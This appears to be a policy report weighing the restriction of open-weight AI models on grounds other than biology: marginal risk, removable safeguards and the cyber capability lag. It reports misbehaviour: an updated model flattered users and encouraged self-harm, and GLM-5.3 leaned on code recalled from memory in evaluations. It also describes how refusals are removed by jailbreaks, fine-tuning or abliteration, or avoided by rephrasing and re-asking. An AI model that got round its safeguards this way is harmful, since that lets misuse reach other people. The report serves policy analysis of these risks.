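# The case for restricting open-weight AI models with biological misuse set aside

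## What is being restricted, and what is left when biology is set aside?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Users can reach a closed model only through an interface its developer controls, such as a website. Since at least 2023, governments, AI companies and researchers have argued over whether developers should be free to publish the weights of their most capable models. Those who favour restriction have relied heavily on the fear that a freely available model will help somebody make a biological weapon, but there are other grounds for restriction. Criminals or spies could use a model for cyberattacks, and users can remove its safeguards against misuse. A model might copy itself onto new machines without human help, or pursue aims that nobody intended. People also use models to commit fraud and to make sexual images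 of others without their consent. The question is whether these grounds could justify restriction by themselves.

### What a developer gives up

A model's weights are numbers, billions of them in a large model. During training, a developer runs the model on enormous quantities of text or images and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. The final weights hold whatever the model has learned. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of training Meta's Llama 2 models at around $6 million in early-2024 cloud prices. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the trained model for free and can change it for far less than the original training cost, mostly by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on selected data.

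People often call open-weight models "open-source", but that term properly means more than releasing the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. This hardly matters for misuse, for which the weights are enough.

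With a closed model, every request passes through computers the developer controls. The developer can watch for suspicious use, ban an account, correct a flaw for everybody at once, or withdraw the model altogether. A developer who publishes the weights gives up these controls. The *Background* chapter of a 2024 study for the White House by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) describes the mechanics. A downloaded copy runs on its owner's machine or on rented servers, where the developer neither sees nor moderates what people do with it. Hugging Face, the usual place to post models, can take a file down, but anyone who already has it can pass it on. The French company Mistral instead published one model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network designed so that no single party controls it. A developer who fixes a flaw can post a better version, but that doesn't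 fix the copies people already have.

Licence terms don't make up for much of this. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models even though the licence forbade it.

Still, the contrast between open and closed models is less stark than it sounds. Companies that host open models for paying customers know which models they are running, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with them on monitoring. Very large models tend to run in commercial data centres, where a legal order can be enforced. Closed models also have imperfect safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI systems, reports finding vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it had examined.

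Open-weight models vary widely in size and capability. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at the time, and the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a matter of months. Far smaller specialized models also circulate, including image generators and voice-cloning tools. Kapoor and colleagues note that many prominent image generators can run on an iPhone or a MacBook. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight general text models were about 400 times larger than others. The US government's 2024 category of "dual-use foundation models" excluded models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. A rule aimed at frontier models will therefore usually miss small image and voice models, whatever harm they do.

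"Restriction" is a loose word as well. It can mean any of these:

- A ban: nobody may publish the weights of models above some line.
- Mandatory testing or approval: a developer must test a model, or get permission, before releasing it.
- Staged release: selected users get the model first, and the public gets it (or its weights) later, when problems have had time to surface.
- Export control: a government limits what may leave the country, whether weights or the chips that train them.
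- A ban on use: companies in one country may not run certain foreign models, which everybody else can still download.

Someone can support one of these restrictions and think another useless. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, opposed banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, arguing that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. In the same statement it called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and for tighter controls on selling chips to China.

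### The supposition about biology

This section assumes that AI models, open or closed, add little to what a would-be bioweapon maker could already do. This could be true even if models contain a great deal of biological knowledge and biological weapons are as terrible as anyone fears. A weaker assumption, that open weights add little beyond what closed models offer, would not fully set biology aside.

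Results like those in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) make it worth setting biology aside. In that trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on producing a virus; 5.2% of those with leading AI models finished the core tasks, against 6.6% of those with the internet alone. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds, and *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) traces part of the failure to bad advice that newer models no longer give. AI clearly helps novices on computer-based biology tasks, raising their accuracy from about 5% to over 17% in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026).

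This report also sets aside chemical and nuclear misuse. Policy documents usually group them with biology (the UK AI Security Institute, for example, treats chemistry and biology as a single domain), and if they were included, much the same argument could be made about a nerve agent instead of a virus.

Setting biology aside removes a good deal of the case for restriction. Anthropic's statement names cyberattacks, biological attacks and alignment problems as its worries about powerful models, so two of the three remain. But to argue that attackers might gain more from open weights than defenders do, it uses the example of a pandemic virus, which an attacker might make quickly from widely available materials while a defence takes years. The same imbalance may not hold for software, where a defender can send out a fix over the internet, so the case for restriction needs separate evidence of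 it.

One remaining ground for restricting open-weight models is that their safeguards can be removed. Removing a model's refusals harms nobody in itself. It matters to the extent that the refusals were preventing some other harm, so the strength of this ground depends on the others.

### Marginal risk

The assumption about biology concerns what AI *adds* to the risk, and the same question applies to every other ground for restriction. Kapoor and colleagues call this marginal risk, the extent to which open models increase the danger of misuse beyond what closed models and older technologies already allow. They propose six steps for estimating it, which can be applied, for example, to an ordinary scam email that poses as the recipient's bank and asks for a password.

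The analyst first identifies the threat, meaning who the attacker is, what resources they have and how the harm comes about. A lone fraudster is a different problem from a foreign intelligence service. The analyst then considers the risk that exists without any open model, since fraudsters have been writing fraudulent emails for decades. The next step is to consider the defences already in place, which here include laws against fraud and the spam filters in mail services and operating systems.

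It makes sense to ask for evidence of marginal risk only at this point. If the filters catch a scam email equally well whether a person or a model wrote it, the open model has duplicated a danger that the defences already handle. It adds risk if it lets one fraudster send ten thousand emails, each fitted to its victim, that the filters miss. The analyst should also compare the open model with closed ones, without assuming that a closed model would have stopped the fraudster, since a request for a polite message from a bank looks innocent.

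The fifth step is to ask how easily defences could adapt, for instance by retraining the filters, perhaps with AI's help. Last, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions, such as that mail companies will keep investing in filters or that models won't suddenly get much better at evading them.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, one for each of seven dangers, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that this did not make the studies wrong, but it meant the studies could not, on their own, show that open models had made things worse. The steps can also reveal added risk. In their own two worked examples, they found considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people and low marginal risk for automated searches for software flaws. The low estimate applied to the models of early 2024 and assumed that defenders would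 keep the better tools and that more capable models would not upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

Whether a release adds risk depends largely on what it is compared with. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from closed models of the same class, the risk from other technologies and smaller models, and the risk from weights already in circulation. The comparison with existing weights makes sense because withholding a new model does little good if an equally dangerous one can already be downloaded. An awkward consequence is that earlier releases can justify later ones. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, describe how OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in 2025. The company fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, concluded that it was no more dangerous than models already available,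 and published it. Within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese developers, published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

They call this standard a moving target. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a long run of releases, each slightly more dangerous than the last, could raise the total danger a great deal without any one of them failing the test. NTIA recognized part of this problem and warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

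### Four conditions for withholding weights

A marginal-risk analysis does not settle whether to withhold a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot weigh the risks of release against the benefits or account for what is lost by not releasing. It also cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of yet. Four conditions seem to cover what a case for withholding weights needs: the harm is serious, releasing the weights adds to it, withholding them would reduce it, and no measure with fewer drawbacks would work as well.

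The harm has to be serious because withholding a model's weights always means losing some benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone. Researchers can inspect the model's internals and repeat an experiment on it years later, when a closed developer might have retired the version they used. Smaller companies can build on it without depending on a rival's prices. Even Anthropic, whose business is closed models, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Serious harm can be one catastrophe or a very large number of separate injuries, and people disagree about whether the latter should count in rules for frontier models.

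The marginal-risk requirement is that released weights must add to the harm. Without it, a government could attribute to open models any harm that a search engine or a closed chatbot already makes possible.

Even where open models have made a harm worse, withholding new ones may not reduce it. Fake sexual images are the clearest case. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models had made the problem worse, but that stopping the spread of the underlying image generators was generally not feasible because people already had them on ordinary devices. They thought a crackdown on versions tailored for such images was feasible and warranted. Withholding the next frontier language model would not remove the image generators already in circulation. A law in one country also doesn't stop a developer in another from publishing, and Anthropic concedes that the testing it favours would have to be global,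 including China, to be effective.

If better spam filters, quicker removal of images or prompt software repairs would reduce the harm as much while preserving the benefits of open models, withholding weights is the wrong tool. NTIA's 2024 *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised leaving weights unrestricted for the time being, continuing to collect evidence and staying ready to act. A testing requirement that lets most models through is much easier to justify than a ban.

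People who favour restriction can fairly object that such a test works too late. NTIA conceded that because most research examines models already released, evidence strong enough to justify withholding a model might appear only after its release, when nobody can take it back. One response is to vary the evidence required with the stakes, requiring less proof for a possible catastrophe than for a minor harm. Another is to look for the evidence earlier. OpenAI's trial of gpt-oss shows that a developer can check before release what a model will do if someone deliberately trains it for harm. Anthropic's case for mandatory testing also rests on the idea that developers should test open models before release to find out whether they pose an increased risk.

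## Can the safeguards on a released model be kept in place?

The safeguards on a released model probably can't be kept in place against someone who wants to remove them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and can change the weights, so a safeguard lasts only while the person running the model wants it or doesn't bother to remove it. This argument applies equally to hacking, fraud and sexual images. How much it matters depends on how hard the safeguards are to remove and what the model can do without them.

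### Safeguards around the model

Developers protect a closed model partly with software outside the model. Programs may screen each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user, and staff may investigate an account that repeatedly triggers these checks. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic reports that between December 2025 and August 2026 its investigators disrupted attempts to use Claude for cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance and scams, among other things, and used what they learned to strengthen the safeguards. These are only the cases Anthropic caught, so we can't tell from them how many it missed or whether the people it stopped went on to use something else.

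Developers can't enforce external filters on a model that people have downloaded, because the filter is a separate program that those people can choose not to run. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. The filters are still useful to people who want them. A business might well install Shieldstral, a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral that checks text and images against rules written in plain language, but a criminal wouldn't.

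The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that a developer permanently loses these options once it releases a model's weights. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

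Closed developers also make versions of their models without some safeguards, but they choose who gets them. Anthropic's Mythos is a version of its Claude Fable 5 model without the cybersecurity safeguards, and the journalists Baptista and Chen report that Anthropic offers it only to vetted organisations. A developer who publishes weights lets anyone decide whether to use a version without safeguards.

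### Safeguards inside the model

Developers also fine-tune a model to decline harmful requests. This refusal training changes the weights, so its effects are included in the download, but it mostly changes what the model tends to do with its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place. Casper and colleagues explain that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and that developers have found it very hard to remove afterwards. An attacker therefore only has to change how the model responds to harmful requests, without teaching it anything new.

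A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's refusals, and jailbreaks work on open and closed models alike. Someone who has the weights can also remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model, or suppress them by editing the weights directly, a technique called "abliteration".

Removing a released model's safeguards by fine-tuning takes little effort. Each step of fine-tuning uses a small batch of examples to adjust the model's weights slightly. Casper and colleagues found that attackers could consistently undo the best refusal training within dozens of steps. People have already made thousands of modified open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. A casual misuser doesn't need to know how to fine-tune, because one person can remove a model's safeguards and post the altered copy for everyone else to download.

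People can weaken safeguards by accident. In experiments, fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose has led it to behave harmfully, so a shop that adapts a model to answer questions about its products might make it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### What testers found in the GLM models

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports safeguard tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI gave it 30 hacking requests, each with a plainly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly available jailbreaks and used whichever worked best on the model. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

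CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten longer tasks, in which the model worked by itself for up to 300 turns. It received a flawed version of the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and had to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. GLM-5.2 never refused, but the tasks included no stated bad purpose, since security researchers do this kind of work legitimately.

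So the refusals seem to depend on whether the user admits to bad intentions, which an attacker can avoid doing. This fits the findings of SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber tasks, whereas Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. A model that refuses this much will also frustrate a company trying to test its own defences. AISI reported that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, occasionally declined a task, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions), but the testers got round this by asking again a few times.

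Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor model, by two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues then tested those controls for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). In simulations, simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards on.

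Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has campaigned for mandatory testing, so it has an interest in a result like this. But the finding agrees with what SaferAI saw in the earlier model, and partly with what CAISI saw. The figures don't establish a decline from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, because the testers used different tests. It is also unclear whether better refusal training explains Claude's success, since a closed model can also have filters around it.

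A good score on any of these tests would be less reassuring for an open-weight model than for a closed one. CAISI used only prompts in its tests and did not modify the weights, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. CAISI adds that people who run an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist jailbreaks.

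One safeguard that did hold up was resistance to agent hijacking, in which instructions hidden in, say, an email make a model reading it on a user's behalf act against that user. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2 and none succeeded, though the model held out for less time than the closed American models when automated methods searched for new attacks. People who download a model have good reason to keep this safeguard because it protects them. The safeguards that a release puts in doubt are those meant to protect other people from the user.

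### Attempts at a lasting fix

One response is to make the weights themselves resist tampering. In tamper-resistant training, the developer typically simulates an attack during training and adjusts the model so that the attack achieves less. A related method, unlearning, tries to erase dangerous knowledge from the model. Researchers often report that their defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. But Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attack these defences, the best last only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Defences that survive longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

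Part of the problem is that developers train their models against a narrow set of attacks, and a defence that holds against one kind of tampering can fail against another. Even if this improves, tampering looks cheap. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Attackers might find it harder to get suitable training data than to pay for the computing, but nobody seems to know how much of an obstacle this is.

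A more promising idea is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model doesn't learn it. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper led by Kyle O'Brien, also an author of the review with Casper, tested this by filtering texts related to biological threats out of the pretraining data. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing that went into training the model. The resulting model knew much less about the subject and resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning, compared with several hundred for other defences. An attacker has to teach such a model the subject, which is more work than getting it to talk about something it already knows.

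The filter removed many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones. The model could also still answer questions about biological threats when the researchers gave it the relevant information, such as a textbook or a scientific paper. This matters a good deal because many models can now search the web. However, Casper and colleagues knew of no test on realistic tasks that compared a model without the knowledge but with a search tool to a model with the knowledge. Wallace and colleagues applied a version of filtering to gpt-oss in 2025 and found it ineffective.

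Would it work for hacking? Casper and colleagues treat this as an open question, and there are reasons for doubt. Filtering seems to work best on a body of factual knowledge with recognisable edges. A filter can spot documents about dangerous viruses, and most users will never miss them. (The subject can't be too small, though. Filtering has worked for whole fields of science or engineering and has done worse on niche topics, perhaps because a model can piece together the missing part from what surrounds it.)

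Coding knowledge has no clear boundary between harmful and harmless parts. Finding a flaw in a program requires understanding how programs work, which a model learns from an enormous quantity of ordinary code. The same knowledge can be used to exploit a flaw or to repair it. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's evaluation of OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5 raised the possibility that skill at cyberattack is a by-product of general improvement in reasoning, coding and working independently. If that is right, a developer can't filter out the hacking ability without filtering out much of what makes the model useful.

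A developer has some control over how dangerous a coding model is, even without a filter that works. Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks. If a developer skipped that practice, the model would presumably be worse at hacking. Others could add it later, but this would probably cost them much more than removing a few refusals.

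Filtering training data has worked best in biology, which this report sets aside. It is no easier to use against fraud than against hacking, because writing a convincing message is also a general skill that a useful language model needs.

Modular training, which the research company AE Studio and Anthropic worked on in 2026, has a similar aim. It tries to confine a chosen capability to a separable part of the model during training, so that the developer can remove that part before publishing the weights. Unlike filtering, it could produce both a full model for vetted users and a reduced one for everybody else from a single training run. The downloaded copy wouldn't contain the removed part, so an attacker would have nothing to unlock. But this depends on a clean separation. If hacking is mostly general coding ability put to a bad use, it will be as hard to confine to one part of a model as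 to one set of documents.

Developers could also publish most of a model and keep the remaining layers on their own computers, so that nobody could run it without their cooperation. Casper and colleagues discuss this as a stage on the way to full release. Withholding layers slows the model down, because each answer requires data to pass back and forth between the user and the developer, and attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part when it is small. Users also lose much of what they want from open weights, such as the ability to run the model privately.

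### What removal adds to the risk

Removing a safeguard does harm only by allowing misuse, so it multiplies other risks. If a safeguard stops nine out of every ten attempts to misuse a model, removing it lets ten times as many succeed, but this adds no harm if the misuse itself is harmless. Listing "cyberattacks" and "removable safeguards" as two separate reasons for restriction therefore counts the same risk twice.

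The multiplier also varies with the kind of misuse. It is large where a closed model would have refused, as Claude Opus 4.7 did with SaferAI's hacking tasks, and close to one where the closed model would have helped anyway, as with the scam email made to look like it came from a bank.

People who favour restriction can reply that nobody knows at release what a model can do. Casper and colleagues note that a little extra fine-tuning, or letting a model reason for longer, has raised performance well above what the developer advertised. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimated what open-weight models could do, because it made no special effort to draw out their full capabilities. A developer might therefore publish a model that looks harmless, and others might find a dangerous use for it a year later, when it can no longer be recalled.

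I don't think the permanence of a release can justify restriction by itself. Permanence applies to every model, including weak ones, so if it were sufficient, it would rule out publishing any weights. It also matters less as a model ages. A model from 2024 will be downloadable forever, but an attacker who can download a much better one from 2026 has little use for it. The argument is strongest for a model that goes well beyond anything already available, because a wrong estimate of its risk would have serious consequences. For such a model, permanence is a good reason to leave a wide margin for error.

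So far, the visible harm from GLM-5.3 is small. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports the view of Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*. On 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights, Lambert saw no serious attack publicly attributed to the model, and he thought this weakened the argument for banning open models. This is some evidence, but a month is a short time, and investigators may not be able to tell which model an attacker used. Researchers are developing ways to mark a model's weights to identify it later, and tests of whether one model descends from another. Casper and colleagues describe unsolved problems with the marks, which have to be hard to notice and hard to remove.

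The other objection is that people jailbreak closed models too. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI, another safety nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that work across many harmful requests) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. AISI's experts found one for GPT-5.5 that drew forbidden answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts on its own. If a closed model's safeguards fail this badly, publishing its weights removes very little protection.

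The usual answer is that a closed developer can fix a jailbreak. OpenAI did update its safeguards after AISI's finding, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked. A stronger argument seems to be that using a jailbroken closed model remains risky for the attacker. The developer may notice, close the account and pass information to the police, and the attacker then needs a new account and perhaps a new jailbreak, whereas an altered open-weight copy keeps working. This difference hardly matters to somebody with a single forbidden question, but it could matter a lot to a hacking campaign that sends thousands of requests over several weeks.

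Since a developer can't count on a model's safeguards surviving, it makes sense to test what the model can do without safeguards before deciding whether to release it, as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned gpt-oss for malicious tasks. When Casper and colleagues published their review in March 2026, they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test. Three months later, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without reporting any results on its safeguards.

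## How good are open-weight models at cyberattacks?

In 2025, open-weight models were mediocre at cyberattacks, at least compared with the best closed models. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues at the company fine-tuned it for malicious tasks. As part of this work, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed program or computer to find a hidden piece of text. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which itself fell short of the "High" level of cybersecurity capability in OpenAI's safety policy.

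That result is out of date. By autumn 2026, an open-weight model could work out which flaw a published Firefox patch fixed and build a working attack before users received the update. Closed models had improved very quickly in the meantime, and open models had followed some months behind.

### The lag in mid-2026

Testers usually express the gap between open and closed models as a lag. They give both the same tasks, find the closed model with the closest scores to the open model's, and count the months between the two release dates. If the lag is four months, anyone can download a model about as capable as the best closed models were four months before its release.

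In July 2026 AISI published its first study of this kind, covering GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. One part used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as breaking into a website or taking apart a finished program. AISI sorted the tasks by the experience a person would need: 18 for a technical person who knows little about security, 25 for an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

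At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models that came out four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

A real attacker has to combine many such steps, so the other part of the study used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been among the best closed models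 at hacking.

AISI used the two parts to estimate a lag of four to seven months. In its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

The open models were also cheaper to run:

| Model | Full run on the simulated network | Average cost per short task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | about $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | about $46 | $6.12 |
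| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | about $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | $1.19 | $0.28 |

AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may vary. The cost of a network run is for the full 100 million tokens, however far the model got, and DeepSeek made much less progress for $1.19 than Opus 4.5 did for $85. The cost per task is a fairer comparison. AISI paired GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with Opus 4.5, and counted only the tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. On those tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about one forty-fifth as much as Opus 4.5. An attacker who wants to try the same simple attack on thousands of targets might care more about the cost per task than about which model is the most skilled.

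AISI cautions that its ranges have no human defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and that attacks start with the intruder already inside the network. It treats the comparison from the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few ranges. It also couldn't tell whether a model that stalled lacked a particular hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan. If the problem was keeping track of long plans, developers may fix it while training their models to do ordinary office work.

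CAISI reached a similar figure by another route, placing GLM-5.2's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6. It pools the results of many tests using item response theory, which psychologists developed for marking exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures, then scales ability so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to about 91%. This allows comparisons between models that have not all taken the same tests, but it reduces hacking ability to a single number. A model that is good at finding flaws and bad at exploiting them could get the same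 score as a model with the opposite strengths.

GLM-5.2 scored far below the top model on ExploitBench, which covers 41 real flaws in Chrome and is the source of the ten exploit-building tasks in CAISI's safeguard tests. A model's score is the share of milestones it reaches on the way to a complete exploit. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first gave only to selected organisations.

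AISI and CAISI then worked together on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were due to come out in late July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. In one of its ten runs, K3 completed the whole attack. On ExploitBench it scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. (That is a little higher than the score GLM-5.2 got in CAISI's own report, so a difference of two or three points between tests probably means nothing.)

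K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most severe result an exploit can have, which means making the target run whatever code the attacker chooses. The best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, so K3's overall score understates how far it trailed them.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, about two months after GLM-5.2. Blanco reports that, according to Z.ai, the two models share the same base and every gain came from post-training, the later stages of training that shape a model's skills and behaviour. Z.ai says that hacking ability grew faster than the company expected and that GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on exploitation tests.

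Other testers agree that the jump was large. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, according to the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as quoted by Fasano and colleagues. Fasano and colleagues, who tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic, concluded that, like Mythos Preview, it is strong at building complete exploits without human help.

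How good open-weight models are at cyberattacks depends on the task. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's own comparison of GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can read code, find a security flaw and confirm that it is real, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a timed test of attack development, GLM-5.3 finished 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 finished 181 and 247. Mythos 5 gained much more from the extra four hours, which might mean that GLM-5.3 stops making progress sooner on the harder tasks.

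The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on whole attacks in 13 scenarios based on real incidents (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). The model had to choose a route into a simulated network and recover when an approach failed. It refused none of the scenarios and completed three at least once. Irregular had not seen a better result from an open-weight model.

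High scores for finding flaws in well-known software may exaggerate what a model would find in unfamiliar code. In separate tests, Irregular's researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. When they reviewed the transcripts, they found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined. A model that remembers the original program can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this doesn't help it find a flaw that was always there. Closed models also do this, so it doesn't obviously distort the comparison between open and closed models.

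Z.ai's account of the training also gives an example of a model whose release tests understated what its weights could become. If GLM-5.3's gains came only from further training, then the GLM-5.2 weights that people downloaded in June needed only more training to reach twice the exploit-building ability. An outsider would have needed Z.ai's training methods and a lot of computing power to do this, and nobody seems to have done it.

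### Why the estimates differ

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which estimates that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking ability, is level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The lag in general capability was only four months as of May, according to Epoch's *Open-weight models* page.

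Epoch's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag is longer than the four months that AISI and CAISI found on most tests of the weaker GLM-5.2. It also seems to conflict with the comparison to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced only about four months before GLM-5.3 came out. The estimates measure somewhat different things, so the longer lag doesn't show that open models fell further behind over the summer.

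Part of the difference comes from which skills the tests cover. In June, Epoch AI built a version of its index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model constructs exploits. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 trails most at that skill. AISI's short tasks cover a wider range of skills, and a test that covered only finding flaws would have put GLM-5.3 about level with Mythos 5.

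The measured lag between open and closed models also depends on how testers match them, particularly after a sudden jump. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch's index. Suppose an open model released in August scores halfway between the best closed models of February and Mythos Preview in April. A tester could correctly report a lag of six months by matching it with the closest model it has overtaken, or four months by counting from when a closed model first reached that score, since Mythos Preview was the first to do so.

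AISI and CAISI tested the closed American models with their outside filters switched off, a form the public couldn't buy. That is the right way to measure what a model can do, but it overstates how much an attacker gives up by choosing an open model. A hacker may well get more help from a model that is six months behind and never refuses than from a better one that keeps refusing.

A lag measured in months can also hide changes in the ability gap. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 80% reliability. For the best closed models, this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, an open model four months behind can handle tasks a little over half as long as the best closed models can (1/2^(4/4.7), or about 0.55), and one seven months behind can handle tasks a little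 over a third as long. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above this trend. If closed models are now improving faster, the lag in months could shrink while the difference in ability stays the same or grows.

### The patch-gap experiment

These tests all use problems picked in advance. Epoch AI also tried GLM-5.3 on Firefox, which about 200 million people were using at the time. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe an attack on the patch gap, the time between the publication of a security fix and its arrival on users' machines. Firefox's code is public, so a fix is visible before the release that contains it. Anyone can read the fix and try to work out the flaw it repairs while that flaw is still in users' browsers.

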